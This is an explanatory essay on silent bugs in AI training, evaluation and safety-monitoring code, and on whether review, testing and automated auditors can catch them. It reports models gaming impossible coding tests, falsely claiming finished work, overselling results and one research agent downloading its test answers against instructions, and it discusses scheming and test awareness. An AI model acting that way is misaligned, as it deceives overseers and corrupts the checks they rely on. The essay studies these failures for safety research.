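OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and many of its training examples mentioned goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. The company added an instruction to Codex to discourage these mentions.

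The mentions of goblins were harmless and unusually easy to spot, because users could see the word and researchers could count it. A reward that made a model slightly too ready to accept doubtful results could spread that tendency in the same way, but researchers would have no single word to search for.

The chain-of-thought errors could leave similar traces in later models, and those would be harder to identify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5's reasoning text was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Reasoning can become denser for many other reasons, including training on harder problems, so this is not evidence that the error happened again or that Mythos 5 inherited its effects.

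### Who wrote the faulty code

None of these accounts attributes the errors to AI-written code. Researchers introduced the 2019 bug when they reorganised their program, years before coding agents existed. Anthropic calls its 2026 mistake a "technical error" and does not say who or what wrote the code. Redwood's review does not link OpenAI's grading errors to an AI author, and OpenAI attributes the goblins to a reward whose effect it had not foreseen. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often AI systems make mistakes in training code. They do show that mistakes can get past the checks at leading laboratories, including mistakes that break a laboratory's own rules.

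Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as laboratories hand over more of the work to AI systems, because current systems mainly try to do well in ways that training might check. An agent asked to build an environment would make sure that the grader ran and gave sensible scores, but might not ask whether the grader should see the model's reasoning. This is still a prediction. In the goblin investigation, Codex, an AI system, helped find the error. It compared training outputs with and without creature words, and the faulty reward stood out immediately.

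## Why are errors in safety tests and monitors hard to notice?

People usually look for a bug when a result disappoints them. If a new model scores badly on a coding test, its developers will check the test before they accept the score. They have less reason to doubt a test that shows the model misbehaving less often than the last one, because that is the result they were working for. A bug that makes a model look safe can therefore go unnoticed longer than one that makes it look weak. The errors that exposed chains of thought to graders also left the scores looking normal.

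### A scorer that passes what it cannot read

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 transcripts of a model, and the model misbehaves in 100 of them. A second model, the judge, reads each transcript and labels it "behaved" or "misbehaved". Sometimes the judge gives no usable answer, perhaps because the transcript is too long or the judge refuses to discuss it. The scoring program then receives Python's empty value, `None`.

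```python
def passes(verdict):
    return verdict != "misbehaved"
```

Since `None` is not equal to "misbehaved", the function counts every unreadable transcript as a pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts show misbehaviour and the judge cannot read 50 of those 100. The program then reports 50 cases of misbehaviour, or 5%, when the true rate is 10%.

| Treatment of the 68 unreadable transcripts | Reported misbehaviour |
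|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |
| Leave them out | 50 of 932 (5.4%) |
| Count them as failures | 118 of 1,000 (11.8%) |

Leaving out the unreadable transcripts hardly helps, because they include half of the bad transcripts but only 2% of the good ones. Counting them as failures gives a rate of 11.8%, which is slightly too high, but somebody would probably notice the error. Developers would read the 118 failures to find out what had gone wrong and see that 68 of them had no verdict.

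Developers who saw the 5% figure might also read the 50 failed transcripts. All 50 would show real misbehaviour, so the developers could reasonably conclude that the scorer was accurate. The mistakes are among the 950 passes, which nobody has a particular reason to open. Reading a random sample of 100 passes would make the error easy to find, because the sample would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one of the 50 that were wrongly passed.

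The same bug can also make safety appear to improve when it hasn't. If the next model misbehaves just as often but writes longer transcripts, the judge might fail to read 70 of the 100 bad ones. Reported misbehaviour would fall from 5% to 3%.

Monitors have the same weakness. Reviewers will complain if a monitor raises too many false alarms, but missed cases only reduce their workload. About 50 transcripts a week reach a human reviewer at Anthropic. If a bug removed a tenth of them, the count would fall to 45, which is within the normal variation of about seven either way. If it removed half, the reviewers would notice the drop but might think the model was behaving better.

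### Which errors survive

Suppose that bugs are equally likely to improve a result or worsen it. If developers catch a share *g* of the bugs with a welcome effect and a share *b* of those with an unwelcome effect, then

share of surviving bugs that flatter the result = (1 − *g*) / ((1 − *g*) + (1 − *b*))

If half of the original bugs were flattering, *g* was 20% and *b* was 80%, four fifths of the surviving bugs would be flattering. Nobody has published *g* or *b* for a laboratory, so this example only illustrates the mechanism.

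Bugs in tests for dangerous abilities may tend to make a model look safe, because most faults in a test environment stop the model from doing something and so lower its score. Suppose a test measures whether a model can break into a computer, but the target computer is switched off. Every attempt fails, and the model appears harmless. Developers would find this low score reassuring, whereas a low score on a coding benchmark would disappoint them.

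Capability researchers also accept flattering errors, such as higher scores from leaked test questions. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) describes another error that inflates scores. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade. Such tasks also make good training environments, so models are especially good at them, and the scores overstate what models can do elsewhere. Safety researchers don't always hope for good behaviour. Someone writing a paper about deceptive models may be pleased to find deception and slow to suspect the test.

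The bias therefore depends on what people hope to find rather than on whether they work on capabilities or safety. But errors about capabilities are more likely to be corrected later. A company that overestimates its model's coding ability will hear from customers whose code doesn't work. Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that capability research can usually get fairly direct feedback at tolerable risk, for instance by letting a model trade with real money. The equivalent test for a very powerful model's safety would be to release it and see whether a catastrophe followed. The public points out plenty of milder failures, such as a chatbot that flatters its users, so the difference applies mainly to rare and severe ones.

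### Faults in real evaluations

The best-documented faults in evaluation code are in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real open-source projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 to correct an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the original tests were often so specific that they could reject correct solutions. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

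Many faults survived that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and a further team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not mention, and the other seven had various other faults.

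One task was to write a tool that reads Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the instructions, so a working solution with any other function name would fail.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers looked only at problems that a model often failed. The 82 faulty problems they found make up 16.4% of the full 500, so the overall share is at least that high. An audit that checks disappointing results first, as this one did, is also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, a test that accepts wrong solutions, because models tend to pass such tests.

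OpenAI also found an error that inflated scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, its score was 6.2 percentage points too high, slightly more than the six points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

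The model's implausibly good results exposed the leak. A model that passes every safety test seldom raises the same suspicion, because it might simply be well behaved.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it later estimated that many SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed".

The same faults can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI had adapted SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks potentially dangerous capabilities. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model seem less capable than it is, and OpenAI gave the benchmark's role in the framework as a reason for improving it in 2024. This counts against a strong version of the asymmetry argument, because the company was looking for an error that made its models seem less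 dangerous.

Safety and security tests have also had faults. In the BaxBench runs described earlier, the scoring counted some applications as secure only because the attacks on them were inconclusive. It treated a missing result as a good one, like the function that passes unreadable transcripts.

Another fault involved training data. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes that the company found a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. After Anthropic removed the dataset, the final model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike thinks such awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in recent models' scores. He also calls the company's main alignment measure "very imperfect". In it, one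 AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Whether anyone notices a wrong result depends partly on the kind of task. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, involves many questions with no agreed way to check the answer. In November 2024, Leike described this on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, as a difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks.

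*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses his terms "crisp" and "fuzzy". A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as they do about whether a mathematical proof is correct. It is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree, as they might about what a research paper implies. Most tasks are somewhere in between.

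Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though the rule is hard to write down. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when human judgement is systematically wrong. In a talk titled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described the problem as a yes-or-no question with a true answer that researchers usually cannot obtain. They have to rely on indirect measures instead.

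Bowkis and colleagues class writing code for an experiment as a crisp task. That fits code that must sort a list or compile, but it fits machine learning code less well because of its silent bugs. In the function that passes unreadable transcripts, a single line that looks like routine programming determines what a missing verdict counts as, which is a fuzzy question. They acknowledge elsewhere that apparently crisp tasks contain many judgement calls about details.

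### The case against automated safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the alignment research. Each generation of agents helps assess the next, which the laboratory can deploy if the assessment is favourable. The researchers assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they do not pursue a hidden objective. They ask whether honest mistakes could still lead a laboratory to believe that a dangerous model was safe.

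A laboratory cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. It relies instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much this evidence shows about what the powerful model would do. That judgement is fuzzy, and people may get it systematically wrong.

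The paper argues that mistakes in AI-written research will be harder to spot than those in human research, partly because of training. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training on the reviewers' ratings removes 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 8 noticeable and 20 hidden errors remain. The hidden share rises from 20% to 71%, but the total falls from 100 to 28. The work is therefore better overall, although a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has learned less than before. The paper also suggests that AI research might contain more errors than human research after review, but this does not follow from the effect of training alone.

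AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers do not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

There is some evidence that current models hide failures on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. False reports are easy to recognise when the task is impossible, but rarely in research. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* adds that models oversell their work mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program.

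Even correct research can lead to a false conclusion if its uncertainties are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be worthless.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the chance of scheming was 20% before the papers, or odds of 1 to 4. A model that is not scheming would pass every paper's test. A scheming model would pass each test half the time if the shared theory is right, but would pass all of them if it is wrong. If the chance that the theory is wrong is *s*, then after *n* favourable papers

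new odds = old odds × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2^*n*)

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if *s* = 0 | Chance of scheming if *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

A laboratory that relied on ten papers and ignored a 10% chance that the theory behind them was wrong would underestimate the risk about a hundredfold. More papers of the same kind would barely help, because the odds can never fall below *s* times their original value. A defect in shared code would have the same effect, for example if all ten experiments used the function that passes unreadable transcripts.

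Human researchers can make correlated errors because they share theories and software. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated among AI systems doing research, because copies of one model have the same parameters and training. These systems may also produce so many papers that people lose track of which ones depend on the same assumptions.

The last part of the argument is that alignment researchers cannot rely on later work to correct their errors, as scientists usually can. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. The mistake slowed their research. If a laboratory wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, it may deploy the model before anyone finds the error, and the consequences could be catastrophic.

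The paper argues that this could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. The argument is strongest if dangerous behaviour appears suddenly in a much more capable model. If models change gradually, laboratories can learn from minor failures in each generation. For Griffin, central points of disagreement are how large the jump in capability will be and how far lessons from today's models will apply after it.

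Leike is more optimistic. He concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025, but he thinks researchers can measure success in many areas of alignment well enough for AI systems to work on them. He also argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They only need to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still read, and trust it to continue from there. This addresses the worry about unfamiliar arguments better than the worry about ordinary bugs, which people often miss even in code they can read.

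### What automated researchers can already fix

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, tested how far AI systems can get when success is measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems to reduce, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes and read one another's results.

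Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would close half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions.

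The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). These figures are somewhat too high because most are the best of about 150 noisy scores. But the top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which is much harder to explain by luck. Other methods, chosen partly using the held-out scores, also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every problem.

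The held-out results are good evidence that automated researchers can make real improvements without close human guidance. They are also evidence against the idea that agents would only learn to exploit the benchmarks they were given. However, the gains did not carry over when the agents worked with only one benchmark.

The study measured side effects less well. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly harmed general ability, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. The best methods lowered the score for following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would have been 1 in 1,024. The results are not fully independent, because they used the same questions and some of the same models, but together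 they suggest a real decline that the check was too weak to detect in any single case.

Chen and colleagues argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a method works. But people and AI systems write the benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified shows how long a faulty one can last. The researchers inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each benchmark before using it. If a scorer were wrong about 5% of answers, as in the example of the unreadable transcripts, a sample of 25 would have a 72% chance of including at least one wrongly scored answer.

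Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, and it also approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of the 39 cases involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. If the researcher and the checker share a blind spot, neither will notice the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of correlation. The held-out tests are a better safeguard against it because some use fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

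In a further experiment, closer to a laboratory's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its training closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the comparison lacks the independent test that made the main results convincing.

No agent in these experiments had to decide whether a model was safe overall. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they list unknown and rare failures as an unsolved problem. If nobody has written a benchmark for a failure, automated researchers have no score to improve, and a model can have that failure and pass every existing test.

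## Can review, testing and other AI systems catch the errors?

Review, testing and AI checkers can catch many errors in AI-written code, including some silent ones. In 2026 the best AI reviewer found 72% of the bugs in a large benchmark, and in 2025 a monitoring tool detected 18 of 20 silent training errors. But people had already recognised all of these as errors. These checks are much weaker when code runs without failing and nobody has specified what it should do, for example when a grader receives reasoning it should not see.

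### Human review

People could not read everything that a large population of AI researchers would write. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, compares the output of 10,000 agents with the reading speed of 1,000 human researchers. The estimate assumes that each agent produces 1,000 tokens a second and that each person reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week:

agents' output = 10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 10^12 tokens a day

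people's reading = 1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 / 7 ≈ 10^8 words a day

The researchers could read roughly one part in 10,000. Lermen projects that this share will fall to one in a million by 2030 if the number of agents keeps pace with computing capacity.

The real gap is smaller because most of these tokens are reasoning, commands and abandoned drafts that never enter the codebase. If one token in 1,000 ended up in merged code, there would be about 10^9 tokens a day to review, roughly ten times what the researchers could read. Code also takes longer to read than prose, and reviewing it full-time would leave the researchers no time for other work. Reading a random sample works for common errors, such as the one that exposed reasoning in 8% of Anthropic's training episodes, but it would usually miss a defect in a single line of code.

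Reviewers also miss defects in code that they do read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs from the history of popular open-source projects. People caught 49.7% of these bugs in review and the rest only after merging. Review probably catches a smaller share than this, because the collection leaves out bugs that nobody found.

Reviewers may also pay less attention over time. Lermen points to research on other kinds of automation, where people double-check less after the first few results turn out to be right. A reviewer who has approved 200 good changes from an agent may only skim the next one.

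### AI review

Yang and colleagues turned their collection into a benchmark, CRBugBench, with 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Each task gives an AI reviewer a copy of the project and a proposed change that contains a known bug. The reviewer can explore the project but is not told about the bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models then judge whether any finding matches the bug.

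Claude Opus 5 listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of tasks. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% overall. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. The agent wrote roughly 34,000 to 44,000 tokens per review, but the report a person would read was only 1,100 to 1,300 words long.

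Other tests found much lower rates. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 bugs from well-known Python projects, and the best systems found about a third. The models were older or smaller than Opus 5, and the simplest set-up made a single request about the changed lines. A commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team could therefore be pleased with a reviewer that misses most defects. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) reported that current tools identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

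Even the 71.9% is probably too high for code inside an AI laboratory. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on two very large private codebases at one company, which could not have been in the models' training data, detection fell by up to 25.5%. The bugs were also harder to see, with only 22.8% visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, checks across files or running the program. Many silent bugs in training code are also not visible in the changed lines.

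Larger changes were also harder to review, with an increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale) cutting the odds of detection by 41%. Reviewers seldom ran code to test their suspicions, and Opus 5 did so in fewer than 10% of its steps. Some reviewers believed misleading comments or descriptions of the change, which is a particular problem when the agent that wrote the description tends to oversell its work.

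More effort helps reviewers catch somewhat more errors. A prompt that encouraged wider exploration raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. But reviewers that also edit the code can make it worse. In the Foresight-SWE tests, some solutions broke after instructions to review and repair the work.

False alarms limit how useful a sensitive reviewer can be. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which twelve models reviewed small hardware designs, some correct and some with a bug. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 48 of them. If it also rejects 2% of the correct changes, 48 of its 67 warnings are right. If it rejects 59%, only 48 of 608 are right, and people may stop reading the warnings.

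Security is a favourable case for AI review because a reviewer can often confirm a suspected vulnerability by attacking a test copy of the program. Lermen notes that Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly strong at both cyberattack and cyberdefence. There is seldom such a clear test for whether a training result is wrong, so an AI that finds vulnerabilities well may not be as good at finding silent bugs.

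### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps most if it notices what the first one overlooks. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share *m* of defects and that the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. Then

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the share of defects that both reviewers would miss if their mistakes were unrelated. The second is the extra share that both miss because their mistakes tend to overlap. The table gives the result for two reviewers who each miss 20% of 1,000 defects.

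| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches 40% of the errors the first missed instead of its usual 80%. This is one reason the defect-removal formula for successive stages of testing overestimates how many defects are removed.

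*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this problem is severe when the author and the reviewer are models from the same family, because they share a design, training data and rewards. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. For example, a reviewer that would count a missing verdict as a pass will not flag a function that does the same. The argument is plausible, but it does not establish how strongly the two models' errors are correlated.

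CRBugBench allows a rough estimate of how often people and AI miss the same bugs. By design, human reviewers had missed half the bugs in the benchmark, and Opus 5 missed 28.1%. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 14% of the bugs. Both actually missed 17.9%, which implies a correlation of about 0.17. People and AI therefore miss fairly different bugs, though the true correlation could be higher because bugs that both always overlook never entered the benchmark. Yang and colleagues found that people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs.

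Using several AI reviewers together added less, raising detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. Two reviewers as good as Opus 5 would together have missed only 8% of the bugs if their misses were unrelated. Reviewers missing the same bugs may explain part of the shortfall, but the benchmark may also have contributed to it by counting only the top five findings, however many agents took part.

CRBugBench also does not measure how well a model catches its own mistakes. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so many were written before coding agents existed. A laboratory where one model writes and reviews most of the code might find a smaller share of its bugs than the benchmark suggests.

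### Checks before and during training

Some faults in training code are detectable before the main run begins. *torchtest2* describes an earlier tool, DeepChecker, which compares a model's initial loss with its expected value. An untrained language model should give every token roughly the same probability, so with 100,000 tokens its loss should be close to log(100,000), or about 11.5. If the loss starts at 3, the program may be giving the model the tokens it is supposed to predict. DeepChecker also checks whether the model can memorise a single small batch. A model that can't is unlikely to learn from the full dataset.

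These checks cannot reveal a fault that appears only after training has started or only on many chips. TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built in 2025, monitors the run itself. It uses rules called invariants, which should hold throughout training, and it works them out from runs that people believe to be healthy:

1. It records which functions run in an example program and how they change the model and the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the parameters.
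2. It uses general templates to propose rules, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this function always changes that value".
3. It tests the proposed rules against the recordings and works out the conditions under which each one holds.
4. It monitors a new training run and reports any step that breaks a rule.

The BLOOM-176B bug shows why the conditions matter, because only some layers were supposed to be identical on every chip. TrainCheck inferred from an official example that parameters must be equal across chips only when the program has marked them as undivided. In a small reproduction of the bug, the faulty step first ran in the second round of training, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. The original developers had needed 10 days to detect the bug. TrainCheck can detect a difference as small as 0.00000001 in a single number.

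Jiang, Zhou and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, and it detected 18 of them within one round of training. Its reports identified the exact cause of ten of those 18. It missed an error that made training stop too early and another that corrupted the saved model, because it did not track the variables involved. Monitors of loss, accuracy and similar measures together caught only two of the 20 errors, both in cases where the model had stopped learning altogether.

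The tool also helped to find six previously unknown bugs, which makes it less likely that it works only on cases its designers knew. In one, a program had given the optimiser an outdated set of parameters, so the training steps left the real model unchanged. False alarms were rare on programs without known bugs. However, 20 errors are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, and six of them came from the study that had guided the tool's design.

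Most laboratories may have nothing similar. In their March 2026 talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang said that engineers still rely on coarse, noisy signals that they sample only periodically.

TrainCheck has a more basic limit because it treats past practice as correct. If the example programs had contained the gradient accumulation bug, which gave tokens in short texts too much weight, the tool could have learned the faulty behaviour as normal. For an entirely new training method, it would have no healthy runs to learn from. TrainCheck would probably also miss a grader that rewards the wrong answers, since the model and optimiser would respond normally to its scores.

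### Errors when a model is run

Errors can also arise in software that runs a finished model, such as vLLM. Engineers can often compare the model running in that software with a slower version of the same model in the Transformers library. *Ekka* uses AI agents to find where the two versions diverge.

The agents first work out which parts of the two programs correspond, since one program may combine three calculations that the other does separately. They then write code to put the intermediate results into the same form. Small differences are normal because both programs round their numbers, so Ekka also runs the slow version at high precision and calculates

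error ratio = (distance of the fast version from the precise result) / (distance of the slow version from the precise result)

If rounding puts the slow version off by 0.002 and the fast version is off by 0.003, the ratio is 1.5. If the fast version is instead off by 0.020, the ratio is 10, and rounding probably doesn't explain the error. In the tests, 99% of correct parts had ratios below about 1.4, while faulty parts had ratios from 3 to more than 1,000. Ekka looks for the earliest part after which the ratio stays high, because an error also distorts everything calculated after it.

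In one of the test cases, a bug in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a common benchmark by nearly 30%. vLLM restricted every layer of the model to recent text, when only some layers should have had that limit. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the bug.

Across 17 real errors, Ekka identified the faulty part 80% of the time on the first attempt and 88% of the time within five attempts. It could name three suspected parts per attempt. A diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also located four errors that developers had not yet explained, and the developers confirmed all four.

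These figures measure diagnosis, not detection, because someone had already noticed that each model was giving poor results. The researchers left out errors that needed very large models or particular hardware, which are common at a leading laboratory. The method also needs a correct version for comparison. A laboratory can write a slow, simple version of a new model, but if the same agent writes both versions, they may contain the same misunderstanding.

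### Audit agents

An audit agent is an AI system that answers questions about another agent's work by searching that agent's code, data and records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors in AI research. They had an AI system write a paper about one of its own projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They planted 36 errors in the paper, each misrepresenting what the code or records showed.

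Eight researchers each had one hour to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the full research records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's abstract describes this as 14 times as many errors. That ratio depends on the first group having found only one error. If the group had found three, the ratio would have been less than five. With so few people, one or two skilled reviewers could also have produced much of the difference. Even if everyone with an audit agent had done better than everyone without one, random assignment alone would produce that split one time in 70. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the agents helped,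 but very weak evidence of how much. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of more complete records, since the second group had both. A laboratory would want to know whether an audit agent does better than an ordinary coding agent, but the first group was not allowed to use an ordinary coding agent. Even with an audit agent, people found fewer than 10% of the planted errors on average.

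A separate test without people suggests that access to the research records greatly helps an AI auditor find errors. The auditor looked for 25 altered claims in a list of 50. Its F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flagged claims that were actually altered, was 0.965 out of 1 when it could search the records and 0.268 when it had only the report. In real research far fewer than half of the claims would be false, so a larger share of the claims the same auditor flagged would probably be false alarms.

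Audit agents also found real errors in the project. One agent found that the research system had downloaded the answers to its own test despite instructions not to. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the download and repeated the later work. Another audit found a silent bug in which the system treated genes as related if their names began with the same letters, which undermined that round's conclusion.

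### Formal proof

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. If it accepts a proof that code meets a specification, the code meets that specification for every permitted input, including those no test would have covered. The specification for the averaging function from the first section could be that, for any non-empty list of scores, the output times the number of scores equals their sum. No valid proof exists for the version that skips the first score, because it doesn't meet this specification for most lists.

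Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, applied this approach to the code that divides a training run among many chips. They counted 79 bugs of this type in three training systems. Let *f* be the model as its designers defined it, as if one enormous chip could run it, and let *g* be the version divided among thousands of chips. Their system proves that

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*

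Suppose two chips calculate parts of a sum and get 3 and 4. The program should add them and give both chips the total, 7. If it skips this step, each chip continues with its own number and training may appear normal. An ordinary test could compare the results with those of a single chip, but no single chip can hold a very large model, and rounding makes small differences hard to interpret. The proof uses exact arithmetic and doesn't require running the model.

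TrainVerify completed proofs for the training plans of Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 671B, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest proofs took up to half a day. To keep the proofs manageable, TrainVerify divides the calculation into stages and proves each stage for smaller tables of numbers, with a separate argument that the result extends to the full size.

The proof covers the plan for dividing the work across thousands of chips, but not the compilers, chips and mathematical libraries that carry it out. It also assumes the designers' definition of the calculation is correct. If the definition averages the loss over all tokens but the divided version averages each chip's average, the proof will fail and reveal the bug. But if the wrong average is in the definition itself, the check will pass, because it only tests whether the divided version matches the definition.

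Nobody has a formal specification for code that trains the model developers want. They want a model to be honest and helpful, but no formula defines which sets of parameters have those qualities. The reward behind ChatGPT's goblins may have been calculated correctly, and a proof of its arithmetic would not have shown that the model would learn to mention goblins. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that every automatic check is only a stand-in for what people intend. Training widens the gap between the check and the intention, because the model learns to satisfy the check.

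Narrower rules are easier to state precisely. For example, a laboratory could try to prove that its own code never includes the chain of thought in the grader's input. Such a proof would have ruled out the exposure of reasoning to graders at Anthropic and OpenAI, but someone would first have had to write down the rule and apply it to every grader.

### Do people need to understand the code?

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a series of steps for handing more of a company's programming over to AI. In the later steps, people stop reading each change. When something goes wrong, they ask what information the model lacked and improve its instructions and checks to prevent the same mistake. Cherny placed Anthropic at the third step and himself at the fourth. He relies on automated review and isolated environments throughout, and advises teams to make sure these work before going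 further.

The main objection is that repeated checking removes only the errors that the checks can see. If a program has *V* defects that the checks could detect and *H* that they could not, and each round removes a share *c* of the detectable ones, then after *n* rounds

defects remaining = *H* + *V*(1 − *c*)^*n*

If code starts with 90 detectable defects and 10 undetectable ones, and each round removes half of the remaining detectable defects (*c* = 50%), about 13 defects remain after five rounds and 10 after ten. By then every check passes, and further rounds achieve almost nothing because the remaining defects are undetectable.

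Cherny's approach deals with undetectable defects by having people keep adding checks that make them detectable. This works if the defects eventually cause a visible problem. A product with millions of users will expose many of them, and a company can usually fix the code before they do much harm. The approach works less well for a training script that runs once or a safety test whose reassuring result nobody questions.

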